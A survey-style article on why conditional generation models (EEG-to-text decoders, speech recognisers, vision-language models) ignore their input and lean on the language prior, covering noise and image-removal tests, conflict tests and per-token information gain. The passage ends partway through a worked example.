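# Over-reliance on the Language Prior in Conditional Generation: Why Models Ignore Their Input and How It Is Detected

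## What does it mean for a model to ignore its input?

A conditional sequence model writes text piece by piece from an input, such as a sentence in another language, a photograph, a recording of speech or the electrical activity of a brain. The text should depend on that input, but such models sometimes write fluent text that has little to do with it. They choose each piece mainly from the words they have already produced, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. Researchers have studied this failure in machine translation, image captioning, speech recognition, decoding language from brain signals, and vision-language models, which are language models that also take images.

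*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) describes a test of GLIM, a brain-decoding model that turns EEG (voltages measured at the scalp) into text. GLIM received random noise instead of a brain signal and still wrote grammatical sentences, some of them beginning "He was the wife of".

### Two sources of evidence

These models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x$ for the input and $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for the output. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole output into one factor per token:

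$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the tokens before position $t$. Each factor depends on both the input and the prefix. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) treats them as two types of context for the same decision. When a model translating the German sentence "Die Katze schläft" has written "The cat", the source word "schläft" points to "sleeps", while the prefix alone favours whatever usually follows "The cat" in English. The formula does not determine how much weight each one gets.

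The input can reach the prediction by two main routes. In an encoder-decoder model, such as the widely used speech recogniser Whisper, an encoder turns the input into a list of vectors and a decoder writes the text. Each decoder layer contains a step called cross-attention, which compares the current position with every encoder vector, gives each vector a weight, and adds the weighted average to the decoder's running state. The rest of the decoder can run without this step. *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* (Miao, Meng and colleagues, 2021) removes the cross-attention layers from the decoder to get a pure language model to compare with its translation system.

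Many vision-language models are decoder-only and have no separate channel for the image. A vision encoder produces a vector for each part of the picture, and a small projection network maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The model then treats the mapped vectors like words in its input sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls this prefix-based conditioning. (Its "prefix" is the image; below, the word always means the output written so far.) Every later position can attend to everything before it. The factorisation stays the same, as *RI-Prune* (2026) sets out for models that take several images, but the model now divides a fixed total of attention among the image tokens, the question and the earlier output.

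### Language prior, teacher forcing, hallucination

The language prior is the model's prediction of the next token from the preceding text and learned language statistics, without the input, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$. After "The banana is", for example, it favours "yellow" whatever the photograph shows. If a question accompanies the image, the question counts as part of the preceding text. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the prior this way for vision-language models and isolates the image's effect as the difference between the log-probabilities with and without the image.

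Teacher forcing means feeding the model the correct previous tokens. If the reference translation is "The cat sleeps" and the model's own second word would have been "dog", the model still receives "The cat" before it predicts the third word. In free-running generation, it continues from "The dog". Training normally uses teacher forcing, while generation in use is free-running. This mismatch is known as exposure bias.

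The distinction matters for evaluation too, because a correct prefix gives the model part of the answer. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes a comparison by Jo and colleagues, who tested several EEG-to-text systems on real recordings and on noise, with and without teacher forcing at test time. Scores for recordings and noise were comparable, so overlap with the reference text could not show that the systems had used the brain signal. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) proposes a benchmark without teacher forcing, partly to prevent systems from scoring well on the language prior alone.

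Hallucination is output that the input does not support. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) describe a system given an English sentence about Republicans Abroad and convention delegates, with a few letters missing. The system produced a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments. They call such hallucinations "detached" because most of the output is unrelated to the source.

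Hallucination describes the generated text, whereas ignoring the input describes how the model produced it, and either can occur without the other. For example, a captioning model can name the wrong breed of dog because of something in the picture, which is a hallucination even though the model used its input. A model that ignores the picture can still produce a correct caption by guessing from the language prior.

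### When a small effect is the right one

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution, the one an ideal predictor would match. A model ignores its input at step $t$ when

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \approx p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \quad \text{although} \quad p^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \neq p^*(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The second condition matters because the true distributions often barely differ, in which case relying on the prefix is correct. *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) points out that a captioning model needs little from the image to write "the" or "of", and that it can predict "sign" from language alone after "behind a red stop". Miao and colleagues make the same point about determiners in translation.

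In the stop sign example, "red stop" presumably came from the picture, so the image did influence "sign", but only through the prefix. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this route in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* Their model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reasoned in writing about how many objects of a given colour a synthetic scene contained. At a chosen moment they blocked attention from the answer to the image tokens and left everything already computed in place. Blocking reduced accuracy more before the model had written down the colours it needed than afterwards. The drop disappeared when the model was given a text description that included the colours, but not when the description omitted them. They warn that finding no drop in accuracy does not prove the image went unused, since individual answers can change in both directions and other pathways can compensate.

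Few tokens in a generated text depend strongly on the input. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each token's prediction changed when the image was degraded, using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics problems that rely heavily on a diagram. Most predictions hardly changed, and those that did were mainly for numbers, geometric concepts and logical operators. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar distribution in a smaller model, and also found that hallucinated words in image captions depended on the image less, on average, than truthful ones. Whether a model ignores its input should therefore be judged by its reliance at the tokens the input should determine, since a low average over a whole text is weak evidence.

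Ignoring the image is a fault only on test questions that require the image. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) separates these questions from those that can be answered from the text alone.

### Sensitivity, benefit and share

"Input reliance" is a loose term. It covers at least three quantities, and they can disagree about the same token.

Sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when the input changes. Huang and colleagues measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

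$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is an uninformative version of the image. Ye and colleagues drop the image altogether.

Benefit is how much the input improves the prediction of the correct token $y_t^*$:

$$B_t = \log p(y_t^* \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t^* \mid y_{<t})$$

This quantity can be negative. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) averages a quantity of this form over a test set to find out whether a translation system benefits from the sentences around the one it is translating.

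The input's share is the part of a prediction that an attribution method assigns to the input, and the rest goes to the other text. Voita and colleagues compute this share for translation and call it source contribution.

A model can be sensitive to its input without benefiting from it. In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a blue banana, and the model chooses one of three words to follow the prefix "The banana is".

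| Next word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| green | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| blue (correct) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The image changes the model's top answer. Measured against the prediction without the image, sensitivity is 0.80 log₂(0.80/0.08) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.90), or about 2.24 bits. The correct answer, "blue", contributes nothing to this sum because its probability stays at 0.02, and for the same reason the benefit is exactly zero. If that probability had dropped to 0.01, the benefit would have been minus one bit. Sensitivity and benefit differ here because sensitivity equals the average benefit the model would get if its own prediction with the image were the truth, and that prediction is wrong. An input can't have a positive benefit with zero sensitivity, because if it leaves every probability unchanged, it can't raise the probability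 of the correct answer.

Real systems behave like the invented one. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight models that answer questions about recordings, and labelled as "Audio-Harmful" the items that a model answers correctly without the audio and incorrectly with it. On one set of 625 open-ended questions, the average score was 67.9 without the recording and 66.0 with it. In the translation systems of Xu and colleagues, deleted letters, stray capitals or one inserted token in the source produced 2,200 cases in which a reasonable translation changed to something almost wholly different. The source's share of the prediction was, if anything, slightly higher in those outputs.

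Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses its input. A common test subtracts a model's accuracy without the image from its accuracy with it. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) points out that if the model is wrong both times, the difference is zero, even if the image caused the wrong answer. In the paper's other example, a model correctly judges that a photograph of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. It will still report a mismatch if the photograph is deleted, so the test again shows no use of the image.

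A model can also give a correct answer while relying little on the relevant part of its input. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) silenced the audio of single words and measured, under teacher forcing, how far each word's probability fell. They tested six speech recognisers and found that 33 to 49% of correctly transcribed words, depending on the system, kept at least half their probability. These shares showed no clear relation to the systems' error rates. The models may have used the rest of the recording, so the result does not show that they guessed those words from language alone, and Sailor and colleagues do not claim that it does.

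### Ignoring all of it, ignoring part of it, and not perceiving it

When GLIM generates sentences from noise, it is close to the extreme case in which a model ignores its whole input. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) deals with a similar failure in speech recognition, where the model produces fluent transcripts of recordings that contain no speech and should have produced no text.

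More often a model uses one part of its input and neglects another. Fernandes and colleagues give the example "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb." The German word for church is feminine, so "it" should become "sie", but a system with access to the preceding sentence wrote "es", as did a system without access. Similarly, in *Good for Misconceived Reasons* (2021), two translation models that received a picture along with the sentence ended up giving the picture negligible weight. This may not be a fault, since *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) found that models use the picture when the text is incomplete and become less sensitive to it when the sentence is whole.

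A model can even ignore the language in its input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that a robot controller carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the layout of the scene already identified one. The controller ignored the instruction because it was redundant, not because of a language prior.

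Failing to perceive the input is a different fault from ignoring it, but the two look the same from outside. If the vision encoder loses the colour of the banana, the model's prediction will be the same with the image as without it, and it meets the formal condition above. So does a model that registers the colour and answers "yellow" anyway. A better encoder would help only the first model. Brain recordings may themselves contain little information about the words. In that case, the true distribution of the words is almost the same with the recording as without it, and no model could do better than rely on the language prior.

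Telling these apart requires looking inside the model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten vision-language models, using 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. Simple classifiers could recover the true colour from the models' early layers about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. How strongly a model encoded the colour hardly predicted success (a correlation of 0.198), while the gap between the two candidate answers at the last layer predicted it well (0.847). These results suggest that the models encode the true colour but the prior then overrides it.

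*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) suggests caution in treating a correct answer in a middle layer as evidence that the model knew it. Zhang asked three models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68 to 91% of their errors, the correct answer ranked first in some middle layer, but transplanting the internal state from a correctly answered example almost never corrected the error. It worked in 0 of 50 attempts in one model, 0 of 44 in another, and at best 1 of 50 in the third. The correct answers in the middle layers may not reflect knowledge of the picture. They appeared in at least 95% of the errors where the truth was "yes" and in under 5% of those where it was "no", as would happen if a middle layer leaned towards "yes" for any picture.

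The transplants are also weaker evidence than they look, because Zhang replaced the state at only one position at a time. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing only the last position also changed few answers in their models (0 to 1%), whereas replacing all the image positions changed 51 to 84%. Information about a picture is spread across many tokens, so a test that replaces the state at only one of them can easily miss it.

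## What happens to the output when the input is removed, replaced or made to contradict expectation?

If a model scores as well on random numbers as on brain recordings, its scores are no evidence that it uses the recordings. The main early studies of EEG-to-text decoding did not make this comparison. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) did so in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, using ZuCo, a public collection of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

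The system they examined has an encoder that turns the EEG features for each word into vectors, and a pretrained text generator that turns the vectors into a sentence. They tried three generators, BART, Pegasus and T5. They trained each one once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. No test sentence occurred in the training data. The table gives BART's BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the reference text.

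| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 in free-running generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

In both columns, the version that never received a brain signal scored slightly higher than the version that received EEG throughout. Pegasus showed the same pattern. T5 may be an exception. In free-running generation, its EEG-trained version scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise, with a similar gap on a second mix of reading tasks. On that mix, though, T5 trained and tested on noise scored within half a point of the EEG result. Jo and colleagues give no margins of error, so a one-point gap may be due to chance.

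### How teacher forcing hid the failure

Earlier studies had evaluated these systems under teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct preceding words each time it predicts the next one. For the models trained and tested on EEG, this multiplies BLEU-1 by 2.6 to 4.5. For the reference sentence "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one," BART's output under teacher forcing was "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The version trained and tested on noise produced exactly the same string. Each word was a separate guess, and the model could predict "it" after "neither is" without any information from the EEG.

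In free-running generation, the EEG version responded to the same film review with "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise version wrote about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Both outputs are obviously unrelated to the review. With teacher forcing, the outputs instead shared many words with the reference, so their scores looked like partial success. The free-running scores of around 14 don't indicate success either, since almost any two English sentences share words like "the" and "of".

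A model that produces fluent text from noise may still use real recordings. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, an earlier EEG-to-text model, generating freely, got identical scores for recordings and noise. But GLIM, which produced "He was the wife of" from noise, recovered less of the reference's content when noise replaced the recordings, so it must have used some information from the EEG.

### Two attempts to find a signal

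*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, from July 2026, attributes much of the failure to the data. EEG from the same person drifts from day to day, and ZuCo contains no repeated readings that a model could use to learn what stays constant. For COFETT, the paper's new dataset, two participants silently rehearsed short Chinese sentences over eight days, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times. The paper also replaces the score with the correlation between two vectors, one that the model produces from a recording and one that a separate language model computes from the sentence.

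On ZuCo, eight systems again scored the same on EEG and noise. On COFETT, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and from 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. BLEU still did not separate the two. The BART-based system scored 14.36 on EEG and 14.18 on noise. Any evidence of a signal is therefore in the vectors, not in the generated text.

The vectors warrant caution for two reasons. The noise correlations for ZuCo and COFETT are identical to the last printed digit, although one dataset is in English and the other in Chinese. Separate runs are unlikely to agree that closely, so the noise figures for COFETT may not come from COFETT. The test set also consists of further recordings of sentences in the training data, so a model can do well by recognising a known sentence, which is much easier than decoding a new one. Adding training sentences from outside the test set brought no further gain.

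The same problem affects a more impressive result. In *NeuSpeech* (2024), Yang, Duan and colleagues used a modified Whisper model to decode text from MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, while people listened to stories. In free-running generation, the model scored 57.68 in BLEU-1 on recordings and 0.0 on noise, so it clearly used the recordings. But the dataset has only 661 different sentences and over 23,000 training recordings, about 35 per sentence. Yang and colleagues split it by recording, so nearly every test sentence must also have occurred in training. The model could have reached its score by working out which of the 661 sentences the person was hearing. A noise test shows that the output depends on the input, but a test on new sentences is needed to show whether the model can decode language.

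### What each replacement isolates

Noise is one of several things a researcher can put in place of the input, and the choice affects what the comparison means.

| Replacement | What it measures | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What the model does with the text alone | The model may notice and decline to answer |
| A blank image or silence | The same, with the usual format and amount of input | A black image is still an image, and could pass for a night scene |
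| Random noise | The same, with no structure in the input | Real inputs don't look like this |
| Another example's input | Whether it matters that the input belongs to this output | The other input may suit the same answer, or suggest a wrong one |
| Noise in both training and testing | How far a model can get if it never has a useful input | It is a different model from the one in question |

A common objection is that unnatural inputs may disturb a model that normally uses its input. Suppose a captioning model scores lower when static replaces the photograph. The model may have lost information it needed, or the static may have pushed its internal states into a range where it doesn't work properly, and the lower score doesn't show which happened. An unchanged score is harder to explain away, because if the model had been using the photograph, the lost information and any disturbance would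 together have to leave the score unchanged.

The objection has less force against Jo and colleagues because they also trained models on noise. Those models scored the same on noise and EEG, even though EEG was the unfamiliar input for them. The EEG-trained models also scored the same on both, though for them noise was the unfamiliar input. Nothing in the BART or Pegasus results suggests that either kind of input disrupted the output.

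Replacing the input with one from another example avoids the objection in a different way, because the replacement is as natural as the original. A model might answer fluently about a blank image only because the image is blank, and a mismatched picture can test for that. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 questions with a black image, with a wrong image from the same domain (another chest X-ray, for example) and with an image from a different domain. A judge model received a caption of the image shown and decided whether each response treated that image as if it supported the question. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated 73.9% of the black images this way, along with 37.5% of the wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of those from another domain.

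All three figures are probably too high, because human annotators who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts rejected about four in ten of the cases it had flagged. The differences are still large. The model overlooked a black image about three times as often as an unrelated picture, perhaps because an unrelated picture gives it something else to describe. A test that uses only blank images would greatly overstate how often this model ignores pictures.

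The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. When Ahmed and colleagues told the same model to answer directly, its rate over all three kinds of image rose from 44.7% to 89.9% on a smaller set of questions. This makes rates from different studies hard to compare. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah and Haque, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 vision-language models on a collection that includes unrelated, blank and noise images. Those figures depend on the particular mix of images and prompts as well as on the models.

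### Answers about pictures that don't exist

The most widely discussed test of this kind removes the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, covering 20 subjects from brain scans to licence plates, and sent them to models without any image or any mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response acknowledged the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage.

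The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most of them. The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number "BYR 3342". GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked what tissue a microscope slide showed.

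These details can only have come from the question and the language prior, and the prior favoured disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any image. More of its answers were diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, than normal findings and refusals combined. The prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the result less surprising, but a failed upload in a medical system could create the same situation.

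The mirage rate concerns what a model does when it has no image. To connect it with benchmark results, Asadi and colleagues define a second quantity, the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Four models were tested on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos. On average, they kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

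The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses, which can raise it considerably. The VQA-RAD benchmark consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the scans would get a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them. On MedXpertQA, where each question has five options, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, which gives a score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both figures lowers the score to 52%.

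The correction also affects one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 48% without images and 76% with them, a gain of 28 points. The paper describes these questions as having four options, so guessing accounts for 25 of the 48 points. That leaves 23 points for what the model could work out from the text, fewer than the 28 that images added.

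Asadi and colleagues also took a language model with 3 billion parameters that could not process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. On the benchmark's hidden test questions, it beat every large vision-language model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. The trained model must have learned regularities in how the questions and options are written. The other models and the radiologists had no such training on the benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show much about how well any of them reads X-rays.

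Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that the model has a cautious mode for guessing and another mode in which it behaves as though it had the image and exploits patterns that it doesn't use when guessing.

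This is possible, but the instruction changed more than the model's awareness. The model also had to write down its reasons, and the request for a guess may have led it to put in less effort. Asadi and colleagues call their account of the mechanism inferential, but the practical consequence doesn't depend on it. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without an image to find questions that don't need one, and this method will miss some of those questions.

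### From a guessable question to an ignored image

High accuracy without images shows that a benchmark is guessable, but it does not show that models ignore images when they have them. If the question alone is enough to get the right answer, a model that studies the image and a model that never looks at it will both be right. Asadi and colleagues say that they do not claim models never use images.

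The study's own data contain good evidence that models do use images. The study removed from three benchmarks every question that at least one of three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions, all of which the three models had failed without images, they scored between 67 and 73% with images. They might have answered some of those questions correctly on a second attempt without the image, but probably not two thirds of them. GPT-5.1 had a mirage score of 63% on the same benchmark. A model can therefore keep most of its accuracy without images and still depend on the image where the text is not enough.

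On MicroVQA, by contrast, which asks about microscope images, the three models scored 15 to 23% on the remaining questions, and guessing among five options gives 20%. There is no sign that the images helped on those questions, whether because the models ignored them or because they couldn't make sense of them.

The share of questions that this filter removes is a poor measure of how guessable a benchmark is. If three models guess independently at random among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of the questions ($1 - 0.8^3$). The filter removed 77% of MicroVQA, and the models could have answered many of those questions correctly by luck.

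How easily answers can be guessed without the image also varies widely between subjects. Ahmed and colleagues found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across the ten domains in their test. An average over domains that differ this much mainly reflects which ones the designers included.

A closer test compares the answers to each question with and without the image, instead of comparing two averages. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mirage Probes*. They label an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image says that it can't answer. They then train simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal states when it has the image. On pairs of rephrased questions about the same scan from VQA-RAD, such classifiers were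 right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for another, where chance is 50%. The model's internal states therefore differ between the two groups of answers, even though the image was present for both.

The nature of the difference is less certain. We would also expect the two answers to match if the model used the scan and the scan showed what the question suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy. Their most accurate classifiers, which reach 96 to 97% on the same benchmark, use the difference between the internal states with and without the image. The label comes from comparing the two responses, so the classifiers' input is close to the label's definition, and their accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems.

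They also hypothesize that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the picture, and in the other, it builds an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They base this on how the classifiers' accuracy varies between benchmarks and have not tested it by intervening on the models.

### One picture and several phrasings

Another approach is to make questions that can't be guessed. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks, each with its original question. For every image, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions. Three drew on the original question, for instance by rewriting it or by first breaking it into smaller questions about what is visible. For the fourth, called Vision-Grounded, Gemini received only the image. The reasoning is that any change in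 accuracy on the same image must come from the phrasing.

All eleven models did worst on the Vision-Grounded questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64.6% on the original questions to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. The highest score on these questions was 42.0%, from Qwen3.5-9B. That model is also small and open, so its score doesn't quite fit the gap the paper describes between open models, at 10 to 16%, and proprietary ones, at 27 to 38%.

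Singla and colleagues then withheld the images from six of the open models. Accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 9.4% on the new questions and to between 5.2 and 8.7% on the original ones, the reverse of what Asadi and colleagues found on their benchmarks. The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Here a judge model compares each answer with a reference, and scores this low would be impossible on a test of yes-or-no questions.

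Without images, the six models could answer at most 8.7% of the original questions, which shows that these questions need the image. This result also undermines the paper's reading of the accuracy drop between phrasings as a sign that models rely on the text. Accuracy fell by 25 to 40 points from the original questions to the Vision-Grounded ones, and losing the ability to answer from text alone cannot explain a fall that large. The original wording may instead have helped by directing the models to the right part of the picture.

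The simplest explanation is that the Vision-Grounded questions are harder. Gemini was instructed to make them extremely challenging, and Claude rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Gemini also made more errors on them, with human reviewers correcting 42.8% of its answers, compared with 12 to 22% for the other three phrasings. Singla and colleagues also trained a small model on the new questions with reinforcement learning. Its scores improved, but better scores on hard visual questions don't necessarily mean less reliance on the text.

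### When the input contradicts expectation

Removing the input is least informative when the input and the language prior support the same answer. A conflict test uses an input that supports a different answer from the prior, so the model's answer shows which one it followed.

In translation, researchers do this with contrastive pairs. Take the two sentences about the Church and its misguided lamb, where German requires "sie" for "it". Instead of asking for a translation, the test supplies two finished ones that differ only in the pronoun, $y^{+}$ with "sie" and $y^{-}$ with "es". The model passes if

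$$\log p(y^{+} \mid x) > \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

One such comparison proves little, because the model may score "sie" higher whatever the preceding sentence is. Another comparison keeps the second sentence but changes the one before it, for example to one about a museum, which is neuter in German and requires "es". A system that ignores the preceding sentence makes the same choice both times and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% if each item counts separately and zero if both items in a pair must be right.

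Tests for vision-language models apply the same principle to pictures. ViLP, a 2025 benchmark, pairs each question with three images. The text suggests the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the other two. VLind-Bench counts a wrong answer about a strange picture as evidence of a language prior only if the model has already shown that it knows the ordinary fact and can recognise what is in the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses the unedited picture for a similar purpose. If a model can't count the wings of a normal animal, its answer about an animal with an altered number of wings isn't evidence about priors.

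Whether a model should rely on its input also depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with two questions about each: what colour the object is in the picture, and what colour such objects usually are. For the strawberry, the correct answers are "blue" and "red". A model that answered "blue" to both would be wrongly using the picture to answer the second question. The paper analyses only pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly, to study how the model switches between the picture and its prior knowledge.

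Following the prior in a conflict test is not necessarily the same as ignoring the input. Consider the blue banana again. Before seeing the photograph, the model gave "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "blue" 0.02. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{blue} \mid x)}{p(\text{yellow} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{blue})}{p(x \mid \text{yellow})} \times \frac{0.02}{0.90}$$

The photograph must therefore be more than 45 times as likely given a blue banana as given a yellow one before "blue" becomes the better answer. A sharp, well-lit photograph easily meets that condition. If the model's vision encoder passes on little information about the colour, the evidence may fall short, and "yellow" is then a reasonable answer even from a model that uses the picture.

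A version of the objection about unnatural inputs also applies to conflict tests. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (2026), Fang, Chen and colleagues point out that studies with counterfactual pictures assume models can handle such pictures, which nobody has verified. They instead look for cases where the text is misleading about an image. In their main example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The obvious word is "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

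Fang and colleagues call a case biased if the model fills the blank wrongly without the image and gives the same wrong word with it. They asked four models direct questions about the images in those cases. Depending on the model, 64 to 93% of answers were correct on whether the right thing was in the image (is soccer being played?), and 74 to 89% were correct on relationships (are the women playing soccer?). Only 16 to 30% were correct when the question was about the false alternative (are the women playing volleyball?). Fang and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise the evidence but that the language prior then overrides it.

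A tendency to answer "yes" could also explain this pattern, because the correct answer is always "yes" to the first two kinds of question and always "no" to the third. A model with that tendency would do well on the first two and badly on the third without recognising anything, much like the middle layers in Zhang's experiment that leaned towards "yes" for any picture. In the unbiased cases, where the image did correct the model's first guess, the models rejected the false alternative 53 to 61% of the time, so they don't answer "yes" to everything. But they may do so more often when the caption makes the false alternative sound likely, and in that case the direct questions have the same bias as the task they were meant to explain. Asking about things that are neither in the picture nor suggested by the caption would help to settle this.

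A related group of tests makes inputs contradict each other. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that accept images, audio and text on 8,000 sets of three conflicting inputs. A set might contain a photograph of a cat, a recording of a barking dog and a written statement about a third animal, followed by a neutral question. Some versions replaced the photograph with a picture of a written sentence, or the recording with a spoken sentence. Each model was tested on four such combinations, for a total of 20 conditions, and in 18 of them the most common response agreed with the image.

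The text in *Tri-PvP* is an input like the image and the audio, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that language dominates in these models. Nothing in ordinary language use makes the third animal more likely than the cat, so the language prior favours neither. The form of the input also had a large effect. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of cases when the image was a photograph and the audio was a spoken sentence. When the image was a picture of a sentence, the figure dropped to 12.7%, and the model most often acknowledged the conflict or reported all three inputs without choosing. Piao and colleagues consider this the right response when no source is more reliable than the others.

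## How many bits does the input add to each prediction?

Ablation and conflict tests compare finished outputs or their scores. A conditional sequence model also assigns a probability to every token, so we can compare its predictions with and without the input at each position. The usual measure is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$g_t = \log_2 \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The pointwise gain measures how many bits the input adds to the prediction of a token. A gain of 1 means the input doubles the token's probability, and a gain of −1 means the input halves it. For the correct token, the gain is the benefit $B_t$ computed with a base-2 logarithm.

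### What the average gain measures

Suppose both probabilities are exact, so that they match the true distribution $p^*$. If we average over inputs and texts, the gain is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}) - H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, X) = I(Y_t; X \mid Y_{<t})$$

$H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. The difference is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the input reduces that uncertainty once the prefix is known. It is never negative, and its sum over all positions is the total information that the input and the output share.

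No real model is exact. A model's average loss in bits, its cross-entropy, is the true entropy plus a penalty for its errors. Write $\varepsilon_0$ for the penalty of the prediction without the input and $\varepsilon_x$ for the penalty of the prediction with it. The average gain becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = I(Y_t; X \mid Y_{<t}) + \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_x$$

The measured gain overstates the input's usefulness when the input-free prediction is weak and understates it when the prediction with the input is weak. An average gain of zero can mean that the input contains nothing about the text, as could be true of some brain recordings, or that it contains a good deal that the model fails to use.

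### Three tokens and their average

In this invented example, the probabilities are those of the correct token at three positions.

| Token | With the input | Without the input | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | +3 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1 |

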